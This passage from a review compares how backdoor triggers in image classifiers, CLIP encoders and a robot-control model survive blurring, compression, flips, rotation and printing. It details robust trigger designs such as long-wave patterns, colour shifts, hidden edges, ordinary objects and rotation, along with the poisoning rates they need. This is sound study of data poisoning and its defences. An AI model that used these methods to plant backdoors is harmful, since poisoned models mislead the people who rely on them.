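| Gaussian blur, 5×5 | 7% | 3% | 94% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 94% | 34–61% |
| Wiener filter, 3×3 | 88% | 11% | 95% | 53% | 5% | 93% | 92% | 95% | 59–70% |
| Wiener filter, 5×5 | 96% | 5% | 95% | 92% | 6% | 48% | 97% | 93% | 38–52% |
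| Brightness, 1.1 | 97% | 75% | 44% | 95% | 85% | 100% | 96% | 92% | 70–91% |
| Brightness, 1.5 | 92% | 76% | 39% | 99% | 84% | 75% | 84% | 83% | 67–87% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98% | 9% | 82% | 11% | 89% | 9% | 98% | 90% | 67–92% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 93% | 9% | 39% | 9% | 70% | 8% | 95% | 80% | 70–80% |

The small Gaussian blur disables or nearly disables six of the eight attacks. BadNets keeps 15 percent of its success after this blur but 98 percent after light JPEG compression. Only FIBA and LADDER survive both blurs. LADDER's trigger consists of long waves, which blurring hardly weakens.

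This blur cuts the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 92.0 to 66.2 percent, roughly quadrupling its errors on ordinary pictures. The larger blur cuts clean accuracy to 39.8 percent, and the remaining ASR of 7 percent is about the base rate for a model that inaccurate.

A Wiener filter also smooths the picture, but it averages flat areas strongly and mostly spares areas of high contrast, such as the black-and-white patch BadNets uses as its trigger. This may be why BadNets keeps 88 percent attack success under the smaller Wiener filter and 96 percent under the larger one, even though the larger one cuts clean accuracy to 52 percent.

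JPEG compression defeats a different set of attacks. FTrojan, DUBA and BELT fail even at quality 90, which lowers clean accuracy by only a few points for most of the models. FIBA's ASR and clean accuracy at a brightness of 1.5 match those at JPEG quality 50 to two decimal places, so one pair is probably a copying error.

Blurring appears to weaken small-patch attacks much less in Hou and colleagues' tests, where One-to-N kept 80.6 percent of triggered pictures in the target class, than in the *LADDER* test, where BadNets kept 15 percent. A blur's strength depends on more than its window size. In Yang and colleagues' checkerboard experiments, a 3-by-3 Gaussian window either left the attack intact or destroyed it, depending on sigma.

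### Larger pictures and newer models

Larger pictures don't consistently help or hurt the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet pictures, Poison Ink's ASR after shrinking and padding rose from 83.1 to 98.2 percent, while SIG's fell from 99.9 to 51.8 percent.

There is less evidence on vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into tiles and compare them. In 2026, Miah and Bi tested one on CIFAR-10 with their full defence, which resizes the picture and, if the label doesn't change, filters out frequency bands. The ASR of BadNets fell from 100 to 17.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. For Blended, the two networks were almost level after the defence, at 1.4 and 1.2 percent. The transformer's clean accuracy in the BadNets test was only 73.6 percent before any defence, so its higher ASR may have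 little to do with its architecture.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing defences on pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use. One of the encoders was CLIP, which learned from pairs of pictures and captions. The first defence, ZIP, applies a transformation such as a blur and then repairs the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The second, SampDetox, adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model.

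| Attack and encoder | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 99.5% (79.1%) | 15.9% (62.2%) | 11.4% (63.5%) |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 99.6% (57.5%) | 48.3% (45.2%) | 32.2% (49.0%) |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a vision transformer | 99.99% (61.4%) | 54.7% (47.5%) | 46.6% (49.3%) |

BadCLIP, tested on ImageNet pictures with an attacker-optimised patch, keeps roughly a third to a half of its success. BadEncoder uses a plain coloured patch and much smaller pictures of house numbers, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the trigger. The two BadCLIP rows are a fairer comparison of encoders, and in them the transformer's backdoor survives somewhat better. In both defences, the repair step may remove part of the trigger or restore it, so the results don't isolate the effect of the blur or noise.

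Backdoors also survive some processing in models that do more than classify. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) uses an object in the scene as the trigger to attack a robot-control model that takes pictures and instructions as input. The ASR stayed at 87 percent or more after JPEG compression at quality 20 and after added noise, and the robot still completed 91 to 95 percent of its ordinary tasks. Neither operation moves the trigger, so these results can't be compared with results for flips or crops.

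### Why the figures disagree

Training has the clearest effect, because two of the papers varied it while keeping the attack the same. Zhang and colleagues trained FTrojan on CIFAR-10 with and without random transformations of the poisoned pictures. After cropping and resizing, FTrojan's ASR was 99.5 percent when training included the transformations and 9.6 percent when it didn't. After shrinking and padding, Poison Ink's ASR was 83.1 percent with the training transformations and 39.8 percent without them. This difference in training probably explains much of the gap between Zhang and colleagues' results for SIG and Blended and those of Miah and Bi.

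Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies poisoned images but can't control the training, yet they trained all the attacks with the transformations to make the comparison fair. Such an attacker would get success rates as high as those in their main results only if the victim happened to use similar augmentation.

A patch that stays in one place during training may tolerate more movement in some models than in others. In the 2020 heatmap, shifting the patch by 2 or 3 pixels cut its success by more than half. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) also moved a trigger around CIFAR-10 pictures and found that models with a high ASR responded to it over a broad region.

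Authors also use the same name for different triggers. "Blended" is a small, faint square in the 2020 experiments but a picture laid over the whole image in Zhang and colleagues' work. "BadNets" is a 3-by-3 patch for Li and colleagues and a 6-by-6 patch for Miah and Bi. A 4-pixel ShrinkPad can move the small patch entirely outside its original position, but the large patch always overlaps its original position by at least 2 pixels in each direction. This may explain part of the difference between 1.6 and 49.5 percent.

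The strength of the transformation also differs, and the drop in clean accuracy is a rough measure of it. Miah and Bi's ShrinkPad cut the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 95.0 to 69.9 percent, whereas the 4-pixel version in 2020 lowered clean accuracy by only about 4 points. Either Miah and Bi's version was harsher or their models had less training on shifted images.

This gauge doesn't resolve every conflict. On CIFAR-10, WaNet had an ASR of 17.2 percent after rotation in Hou and colleagues' test and 87.8 percent in *Spy-Watermark*. The rotation in *Spy-Watermark* cut WaNet's clean accuracy from 91.6 to 77.7 percent, so a very gentle rotation doesn't explain the higher figure. The two backdoors already differed before rotation, with ASRs of 99.9 and 85.6 percent, so their training probably differed too.

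## Why do some triggers survive?

Some triggers survive partly because the model was trained on transformed images, as tests of FTrojan showed. Survival also depends on the trigger, because a model responds to some triggers in much the same way after the image is flipped, cropped or blurred.

### Training on transformed pictures

To stop the model from depending on the trigger's position, Li and colleagues tried randomly flipping, shrinking and padding the poisoned pictures before the model trained on them. Formally, they wanted the network parameters $w$ that achieve

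$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_p^{T(\cdot;\theta)}\,\cup\, D_b}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_w(x),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the settings of the transformation $T$, such as how many pixels it removes and where it places the smaller picture. $D_p^{T(\cdot;\theta)}$ is the set of poisoned pictures after that transformation, and $D_b$ is the set of clean pictures. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output $f_w(x)$ gets further from the label $y$. The inner average is over the pictures and the outer one is over the settings, so the average loss is low only if the model gives the target label for all transformed versions of the trigger and still labels clean pictures correctly.

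An exact solution would need every possible version of every poisoned picture. Li and colleagues instead transformed each picture using one random setting, shrinking it by up to 4 pixels. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19. The last column repeats the ShrinkPad-4 results for models trained with only untransformed triggers.

| Trigger | None | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 | ShrinkPad-4, ordinary training |
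|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Blended square | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 1.8% |
| Label-consistent pattern | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% | 3.7% |

This came with a drop in the label-consistent attack's ASR on untransformed pictures, from 95.6 to 86.0 percent. The attack now works better on shrunken pictures than on full-size ones, probably because most of its poisoned training pictures were shrunken. The model also had fewer examples of this trigger to learn from, about 1,250 poisoned pictures compared with 12,500 for the BadNets patch.

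Li and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. After ordinary training, the maps highlighted the trigger in untransformed pictures but the outline of the object in transformed ones. After training on transformed pictures, the highlighted area stayed on the trigger. They found the same pattern in the routes through the network that contributed most to each decision. After ordinary training, a transformed picture with the trigger activated much the same routes as a clean picture, which explains why the model labelled it correctly.

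An objection is that the test used the same two operations as the training. Jiang, Li and colleagues argue in *Color Backdoor* that attacks of this kind don't work against operations the attacker didn't consider, and that they need much higher poisoning rates. They cite rates of 25 and 10 percent, compared with 5 percent or less for their own attack.

The point about unforeseen operations is at least partly right. If a 15-degree rotation pushes a corner patch out of the frame, training can't make the model respond to it. The benefit can also be uneven. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models this way, and on CIFAR-10 the checkerboard-like SPM trigger kept an ASR of 68.4 percent after rotation but only 9.7 percent after shrinking and padding. They suggest that the model had overfitted to rotation. On ImageNet, though, the same trigger fell to 1.0 percent after rotation and kept 53.9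 percent after shrinking and padding, so it isn't clear what determines which operation a model learns to tolerate. But the strengthened BadNets patch also worked in some photographs of printed pictures, which involve changes beyond flipping and shrinking.

The evidence about poisoning rates is weaker. For the label-consistent attack, Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 2.5 percent of the whole training set, and the ASR under ShrinkPad-4 was still 90.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10 percent, but their BadNets patch had an ASR of only 22.0 percent after shrinking and padding. They also used a wider range of operations, so the difference in poisoning rate may not explain the gap in ASR.

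Li and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to preprocessing the poisoned images. The attacker therefore needs no access to the victim's network, but has to guess which transformations the user will apply.

### Mixing faint and solid triggers

Random positions help a trigger survive operations that move it. For operations that weaken it, Lin and colleagues tried varying its strength. They poisoned 10 percent of the training pictures with a square patch, using 0.1 opacity in half and a stronger patch in the other half. The stronger patches presumably establish the link with the target class, and the faint ones then lower the strength needed to activate the backdoor.

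They measured the average ASR over a range of test opacities and the worst-case ASR, which is the lowest ASR at any tested opacity.

| Opacities in training | Worst-case ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One opacity only | 10.61% | 84.67% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.29% | 98.76% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 79.31% | 97.47% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 87.39% | 98.26% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.77% | 99.08% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 84.32% | 97.43% |
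| 0.9 and 0.1 | 81.24% | 97.31% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 66.98% | 92.83% |

The best mixture of opacities raises the worst-case success rate from 10.61 to 92.77 percent. The paper's abstract gives the higher figure for opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results give it for 0.7 and 0.1 and list only 66.98 percent for 1.0 and 0.1. The other rows show no steady trend, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

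The baseline of 10.61 percent is surprisingly low for what Lin and colleagues describe as the best attack with a single opacity. In their CIFAR-10 heatmap, a model trained only on patches at 0.3 opacity, at half the poisoning rate, kept an ASR of at least 89 percent at every test opacity from 0.2 to 1.0. The mixing experiment probably included test patches fainter than 0.2, which would explain the low figure. If so, mixing helps a great deal with extremely faint triggers, but training on a single moderately faint trigger works almost as well over the rest of the range.

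The experiment by Lin and colleagues changed only the opacity of the patch. It suggests that mixing opacities would help against a resize or blur that fades the trigger, but it didn't include those operations. Mixing opacities doesn't protect a patch from being moved or cut off.

Lin and colleagues found that similar opacities work well across networks of similar size, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network. Fainter training patches are also harder to spot, for people and for software that searches a dataset for poisoned pictures. Clean accuracy tended to be lower after training on weaker triggers, but the loss stayed below 2 percentage points.

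### A uniform shift of colour

An attacker can also choose a trigger that the common transformations hardly change, instead of training the model to recognise a changed one. Jiang and colleagues add the same three numbers $t$ to the three colour values of every pixel, which gives the whole picture a slight tint. The tint has no position, so flipping, rotating or cropping the picture can't move it.

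To see why it survives so much, note that flipping, cropping, resizing, rotating and blurring all make each new pixel from a weighted average of old ones, with weights that add up to 1. (In a flip or a crop, one old pixel has all the weight.) If the old pixels are $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and their weights are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, then after the colour shift the new pixel is

$$\sum_j a_j\,(p_j + t) \;=\; \sum_j a_j\,p_j \;+\; t.$$

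Blurring doesn't weaken a constant tint, because the tint shifts every pixel by the same amount. When blurring averages neighboring pixels, the result is the pixel it would have produced without the trigger, plus the full shift.

In practice the equation holds only approximately. Black padding isn't tinted, although after ShrinkPad shrinks the picture by 2 pixels, the tinted area still fills 88 percent of a CIFAR-10 frame. Very bright or dark pixels may be unable to shift any further. The main experiments apply the tint in LUV, a colour system that separates lightness from colour, whereas software usually averages red, green and blue values.

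Jiang and colleagues compared the tint with eight other triggers on CIFAR-10. For their own attack, they poisoned 5 percent of the training set. The table shows four of the nine triggers. The Filter trigger makes a picture look as if it has an Instagram filter. The DeepSweep defence retrains the model for five rounds as well as transforming the test pictures, so the results in that column don't come from pre-processing alone.

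| Trigger | None | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad-2 | JPEG 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Blended | 96.0% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Colour shift | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

Clean accuracy was between 81 and 87 percent for all four models after each of the three defences, so the comparison is fairly even. The two triggers that recolour the whole picture do about equally well under ShrinkPad and DeepSweep. Their advantage is that every part of the picture carries the same information, so any piece that remains is enough. SPM also covers the whole picture but fails after a crop, so coverage alone isn't enough.

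The gap between Filter and the colour shift under JPEG compression is harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to their search for the best tint, which they say was guided by robustness. But the search scored tints only on how easily a stand-in model learned them and how natural the pictures looked. The scoring included no compression or other transformation, so any gain in robustness is indirect. Perhaps a tint that is easy to learn can be altered more before it stops working.

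The search does help the attack in general. Before any pre-processing, the tints it found had an ASR of 97.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 98.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 92.0 and 87.1 percent for a random tint. The attacker can also run the search without any knowledge of the victim's model, by briefly training a stand-in.

A strong tint is easier for a model to learn but looks artificial, so Jiang and colleagues limited how much the tinted picture could differ from the original on three standard measures. The tint also lowers clean accuracy, especially at higher poisoning rates. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 71.7 percent without an attack, 69.1 percent with 5 percent poisoning and 66.5 percent with 10 percent.

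To test the colour trigger against colour changes, Jiang and colleagues applied a random tint to each test picture and repeated the experiment 50 times. The ASR sometimes fell sharply, mainly when the tint cancelled the trigger, but otherwise changed little or rose. Randomly varying hue and saturation by up to 30 percent during training lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 97.6 to 91.1 percent.

### Long waves

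A uniform tint has no fine detail at all. LADDER, the attack by Liu and colleagues, instead uses patterns that vary slowly across the picture. It treats each colour channel as a sum of cosine waves and changes the strength of three of them. By default, it picks these from roughly the 18 percent of waves with the longest wavelengths. It searches for a trigger with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the better ones. The search favours triggers that a stand-in model learns easily, that alter the picture little and that use the longest possible waves.

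To test whether wavelength is what matters, Liu and colleagues repeated the search with only middle frequencies, only high frequencies, and the full spectrum. All four versions had an ASR above 99 percent on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures. Over the eight blurring, filtering, brightness and compression tests, the low-frequency version averaged 90.2 percent. The others averaged 8.3, 7.3 and 6.9 percent, about what one would expect from triggers that no longer work. (The paper prints 17 to 18 percent for these three because it includes the untouched pictures in their averages.)

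The failures under blur and compression are expected, but the success rates of the middle- and high-frequency triggers also fell to between 9 and 14 percent when Liu and colleagues changed only the brightness. This is odd, because multiplying every pixel by 1.1 makes short waves slightly stronger, if anything. Clean accuracy in these tests dropped to between 71 and 79 percent, so the operation may have done more than brighten the pictures. The triggers from the three searches could also differ in more than wavelength.

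A second experiment controls for this better. Liu and colleagues scaled one piece of random noise to three strengths and placed it in the low, middle or high part of the spectrum. Strength is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the spectrum. Each cell shows the ASR without pre-processing on the left and the average ASR after pre-processing on the right.

| Strength | Low frequencies | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
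|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.1% → 81.5% | 99.96% → 30.7% | 100% → 30.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% → 91.7% | 100% → 31.5% | 100% → 33.3% |
| 1.0 | 99.0% → 96.9% | 100% → 32.1% | 100% → 42.4% |

Since the noise and its strength are the same across each row, this is good evidence that long waves make a trigger more robust to these operations. Making the noise four times as strong barely helps in the middle of the spectrum. The drawback of long waves, also shown in the table, is that the model learns them less reliably when they are faint. That may be why the full-spectrum search did so badly. Short waves are easier to learn at low strength, so little would steer a search over all frequencies toward long ones.

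Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the search to find out what each contributes.

| What the search aims for | Size of the change | Average ASR after pre-processing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 2.94 | 11.4% |
| Easy to learn, faint | 0.40 | 24.9% |
| Easy to learn, long waves | 3.51 | 93.8% |
| All three | 0.32 | 82.5% |

A large change to the picture was thus of little use without long waves. With long waves, the attacker can give up about 11 percentage points of robustness to make the change about eleven times smaller. The result alters each colour value by about 1.5 steps out of 255 on average, so LADDER's cost in visibility is low. (The 82.5 percent here is lower than the 90.2 percent in the main test, even though both are for the complete method.)

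The attack also barely reduces clean accuracy. When Liu and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the training set, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.8 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for a clean model. The attacker needs access to the data but not to the victim's network. When they searched with one type of network and attacked another, the ASR on untouched pictures was at least 99 percent for every pairing of four types, including a vision transformer.

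None of these experiments flips, rotates, crops or resizes a picture, so the average of 90.2 percent doesn't measure how well triggers survive those operations. We can calculate some of the effects. If a wave of length $\lambda$ moves by $s$ pixels, its match with the original wave is $\cos(2\pi s/\lambda)$, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 means light and dark have swapped.

| Wavelength in pixels | Match after a 2-pixel shift | Match after a 4-pixel shift |
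|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Long waves should therefore tolerate the small shifts that disable a static patch. How well a trigger survives a left-right flip is less predictable, because it would depend on which waves the search selected. The cosine waves in LADDER fit a whole number of half-wavelengths across the picture. A flip leaves a wave unchanged if that number is even and swaps its light and dark parts if it is odd.

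### Edges and objects

Unlike the triggers described so far, Poison Ink's trigger depends on what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues trace the outlines in a picture in a particular colour, then use a neural network to hide this coloured drawing in the original so that a viewer doesn't notice it. Flipping or rotating a picture of a car moves the car's outline and the hidden colour together, so the backdoor doesn't depend on the trigger being at a fixed place in the frame.

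Zhang and colleagues also trained a model without transforming the poisoned pictures, which shows how much the design achieves by itself. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with FTrojan for comparison.

| Trigger, ordinary training | None | Flip | Shrink and pad | Rotation, 15° | Crop and resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Ink | 99.9% | 99.98% | 39.8% | 96.2% | 82.4% |
| FTrojan | 100% | 100% | 9.99% | 78.0% | 9.6% |

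Poison Ink holds up well against everything except shrinking and padding, but the edges may be only part of the reason. While training the network that hides the drawing, Zhang and colleagues randomly cropped, resized, flipped and rotated its output, and a second network had to recover the drawing from the result. This training favored signals that withstand these operations. Separating the two explanations would require training the hiding network without the random transformations, or using it to hide a pattern that doesn't follow the edges.

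Blurring could be a problem for this design because it removes high-frequency detail. Zhang and colleagues chose edges partly because they consist of such detail, where a small change is hard to see. Their transformation tests don't include blurring.

Poison Ink's main advantage over other robust triggers is that it is hard to see. Zhang and colleagues showed 30 volunteers pairs of pictures, one clean and one poisoned, and asked which was clean. For Poison Ink, the volunteers chose wrongly 53 percent of the time on ImageNet and 47 percent on CIFAR-10, which is close to guessing. They were never wrong about SIG or Refool, two triggers that also survived many of the transformations. SIG was the more robust attack on CIFAR-10, with a lowest ASR of 97.6 percent over the four operations, compared with 83.1 percent for Poison Ink when both had transformed training. To hide the trigger, the attacker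 must train the hiding network in advance and, in these experiments, poison 10 percent of the data, but doesn't need to know the victim's model.

In *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that invisible triggers are fragile because they change the image so little, and that a trigger can be large and obvious as long as it doesn't look out of place. They use an image generator to add an ordinary object that fits the scene, such as a red flower next to a dog. The object's size, shape and position vary from picture to picture.

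A classifier can learn to recognise a flower from many varied examples, much as it learns to recognise a dog. It should then respond to the flower after any operation that leaves it recognisable. A blur that wipes out a faint checkerboard still leaves a red shape with petals, and a flip produces another plausible flower. The variation between examples also has some of the same effect as applying random transformations to a patch. Wang and colleagues report that their trigger withstands distortions better than most digital attacks do. They tested it on 224-by-224-pixel photographs of dogs and food. On a 32-pixel picture, a flower might be only a few pixels wide, and much of the advantage could disappear.

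A crop can still cut the flower out. The attacker also has to edit every poisoned picture separately. Image generators don't always follow instructions, so Wang and colleagues use a second program to check that both the dog and the flower are present, and regenerate the picture if either is missing. But the attacker needs no access to the victim's training process or network.

Another drawback of using ordinary objects as triggers is that they appear in pictures nobody has tampered with. If the model has learned to treat any red flower as a sign of the target breed, it may mislabel a genuine photograph of another breed in a garden with red flowers. That would lower clean accuracy on such photographs, and a user who noticed the pattern could discover the backdoor.

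## Do digital transformations predict what happens with a camera?

A digital test predicts a physical attack fairly well if it changes the trigger the way a camera does. In the most direct comparisons, digital and physical triggers mostly had similar success rates. But many physical tests use only a few dozen photographs, and a printed or worn trigger changes in ways that flips, crops and blurs don't reproduce.

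### How a camera changes a trigger

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) attacked a face recognition model using five digital transformations to simulate physical conditions. The last column lists some of what each transformation leaves out.

| In front of the camera | Digital stand-in | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance changes | Scaling by 0.8 to 1.2 | Long distances, where detail disappears |
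| The head tilts sideways | Rotation within the picture | The background, which really stays level |
| The camera is to one side, or above or below | Turning the picture in depth | Parts of the face that hide the trigger |
| Lighting changes | Brightness | Shadow or glare on part of the trigger |
| The sensor adds errors | Random noise | Motion and poor focus, which act like blur |

Doubling the distance between the camera and the trigger halves the trigger's width in the picture. A face recognition system usually crops the face and enlarges it to a fixed size, which restores the trigger's size but not the lost detail. Shrinking a picture in software and enlarging it again has much the same effect.

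Viewing angle is harder to imitate. If a flat sticker turns by an angle $\theta$ around its vertical axis, it looks narrower but not shorter, and its near edge looks taller than its far edge. For a sticker of width $w$ at distance $d$, the ratio of the two heights is

$$\frac{d+\tfrac{w}{2}\sin\theta}{d-\tfrac{w}{2}\sin\theta}.$$

A 10-centimetre sticker turned by 60 degrees looks about half as wide. Its near edge looks 19 percent taller than its far edge from half a metre away, but only 2 percent taller from 5 metres. Squashing the picture in one direction therefore approximates the turn well from far away but poorly close up. For this reason, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies projection to its simulated triggers, as well as shifts, rotation, scaling and brightening.

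Printing changes the colours too. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured this with adversarial patches, patterns computed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. On average, 99.34 percent of the pixels differed between the digital and printed versions. Pasting the patch into a picture digitally lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, while the printed patch lowered it only to 0.90. A backdoor may survive printing better, because the attacker can train the model on photographs of the printed trigger.

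### A printed trigger in front of a webcam

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) studied a face recognition network that other researchers had backdoored. The network can output 2,622 identities, and its trigger is a square pattern. Pasquini and Böhme transformed only the square and then blended it into otherwise unaltered photographs, so the results show how the transformations affect the trigger alone.

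The unaltered square had an ASR of 89 percent on people the network was trained to recognize. For most operations, the ASR fell steadily as the operation became stronger. It fell most when the square was moved or partly hidden. Hiding the inner or upper-left part lowered the ASR more than hiding an equal area of the outer or lower-right part. Shrinking the square lowered the ASR more than enlarging it, and changing the sharpness made almost no difference. The ASR stayed at or above 50 percent for every change too slight to see.

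A few changes helped the attacker, including higher contrast and a shift towards the centre of the picture. The ASR also peaked slightly at shifts that were multiples of 8 pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that JPEG compression could be the cause, because it divides pictures into 8-by-8-pixel blocks. But skipping the compression after adding the trigger changed the ASR by less than 2 percentage points, so this explanation is doubtful.

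The ASR was highest in photographs where the square didn't touch the face, but not entirely because of the trigger. Even without it, the backdoored network assigned 32 percent of these photographs to the target class, compared with 3 to 6 percent of the others. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong identities, this base rate would be about 0.02 percent. A second network, which estimated age, had an ASR of at least 40 percent even when the trigger was completely hidden, so its flat ASR curve would look like robustness if the base rate weren't measured.

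For the physical test, eight volunteers sat in front of a webcam. Software took a clean picture of each person and inserted the digital square at a chosen size, angle and position. The volunteer then held up a printed square and moved it until it matched a red frame on the screen. The square therefore had nearly the same geometry in both pictures, which differed mainly in the printing and the webcam.

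The digital and printed squares had similar success rates after rotation, resizing and shifts, though the network was generally less confident about the printed ones, by an amount that varied from person to person. This is good evidence that printing and a webcam don't ruin a trigger by themselves, but the test conditions were easy. The network hadn't been trained on the volunteers, and in the digital tests its ASR on such people started near 100 percent and fell more slowly than on people it had been trained on. The red frame also kept the square facing the camera, and the physical test didn't include hiding part of the square, one of the two changes that lowered ASR most in the digital tests.

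### Photographs of printed pictures

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, printed CIFAR-10 pictures containing the BadNets patch and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary attack failed, while the version trained on flipped and shrunken pictures succeeded in every photograph. That version had also done better than the ordinary attack in the digital ShrinkPad test. However, Li and colleagues used only a few randomly picked pictures and gave no success rate for the photographs, so the experiment can't show how accurately the digital success rates predict those with a camera.

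Wang and colleagues printed three triggered pictures per class and photographed them with a phone. Excluding the target class, there were 42 photographs of dogs and 30 of food. The table shows the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each picture.

| Trigger | Dogs | Food |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2% (78%) | 10% (57%) |
| Blended | 26% (83%) | 27% (77%) |
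| SSBA | 19% (80%) | 43% (60%) |
| WaNet | 74% (40%) | 87% (16%) |
| Red flower (dogs) or strawberry (food) | 95% (81%) | 80% (63%) |

With so few photographs, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 84 to 99 percent for the flower and from 63 to 90 percent for the strawberry. Both still beat the BadNets patch by far more than chance could explain. WaNet's figures mean little, because its models recognised so few clean photographs.

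The ordinary objects had also outperformed the other triggers under digital blur, compression and noise, so those tests correctly predicted which type of trigger would do best on camera. They were less useful for predicting how badly a fixed patch would do, because none of them moves the patch, whereas photographing a print usually shifts and rescales it.

*BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed stickers on models that link pictures and text, and its results fit this explanation. The tests varied angle, distance and lighting, and included bent and partly hidden stickers. The effect of BadNets dropped sharply when the angle changed or the target was off-centre. BadCLIP, which had kept a third to a half of its success after digital repair, was vulnerable to occlusion and lighting. The new attack's trigger, which resembles a QR code, held up better, but the comparison is based on example images.

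### Worn objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven triggers that included sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. After they poisoned a quarter of the training set, six of the triggers had an ASR of at least 98 percent on VGG16, but earrings reached only 69 percent. When the researchers used editing software to move the earrings onto the face and trained new models, the ASR rose to 99 percent, so the earrings' original position caused the lower rate.

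They also trained models on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, then tested them on photographs of people wearing real ones. The ASR for real objects closely followed the ASR for digital ones, so digital editing seems to be a good substitute for photographing real triggers when they are large objects on the front of the face. The same two triggers survived digital blur, compression and noise applied to the real photographs, even where the model's accuracy visibly fell. With some smaller triggers, ASR and accuracy fell together.

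Xue and colleagues object that Wenger's volunteers faced the camera at a suitable distance and that the test photographs closely resembled the training ones. In their own experiment, they poisoned 0.5 percent of the training pictures. Under difficult physical conditions, the attack success rate was 82 percent when the poisoned pictures had gone through the five simulated changes during training, and below 11 percent when they hadn't. Under easy conditions, the attack with simulated changes reached 100 percent. A success rate measured with people facing the camera therefore poorly predicts the rate under harder conditions.

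Chen and colleagues had earlier photographed people in real sunglasses and reading glasses from several angles. For every person, at least one angle activated the backdoor, but that is a much easier standard to meet than a high average ASR. Reading glasses, which cover less of the face, worked less well than sunglasses.

### Rotation as the trigger

*Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses rotation as the trigger. Wu and colleagues rotated pictures of stop signs, labelled them "speed limit 20" and added them to the GTSRB training set. They kept extra background around each sign so that rotation left no black corners.

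They then turned a real stop sign to each angle, checked the angle with a phone's level app and took 30 photographs at each one. The table compares the ASR for digitally rotated pictures with the ASR for these photographs.

| Poisoning rate | Test | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Digital | 14.7% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
| 0.01% | Physical | 0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 55.6% |
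| 0.025% | Digital | 57.0% | 73.1% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| 0.025% | Physical | 24.4% | 71.1% | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| 0.05% | Digital | 65.9% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.05% | Physical | 52.2% | 87.8% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

At 30 degrees and above, the digital and physical results differ by 4 percentage points on average and by at most 11. At 15 degrees, the physical ASR is 14 to 33 points lower than the digital ASR. Wu and colleagues suspect that outdoor conditions interfere more with small rotations. Many ordinary signs also lean slightly, which makes a 15-degree trigger harder to distinguish from a normal sign. The close match at larger angles is encouraging, but photographs of one stop sign are weak evidence about other signs and places.

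Wu and colleagues also processed the photographs digitally and tested them on the models with 0.05 percent poisoning. Blurring lowered ASR by about 30 points, and the drop levelled off as the blur grew stronger. Compression and noise lowered ASR by at most 10 points, even at their strongest. Triggers with larger angles withstood blurring better.

An attacker doesn't have to place the sign at the exact trigger angle, because the models also respond to nearby angles. One trained on 90-degree rotations had an ASR of at least 50 percent from 75 to 110 degrees. Randomly rotating all training pictures by up to 45 degrees almost eliminated one model's response to a 30-degree trigger at 30 degrees, but the model became vulnerable between 65 and 80 degrees instead, which a test at 30 degrees alone would have missed.

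*BATT* (2022) reports a similar experiment with iPhone photographs of real traffic signs. The model assigned every sign at the trigger angle to the target class and classified the signs at other angles correctly, but the description of the test does not include the number of photographs.

### Object detectors

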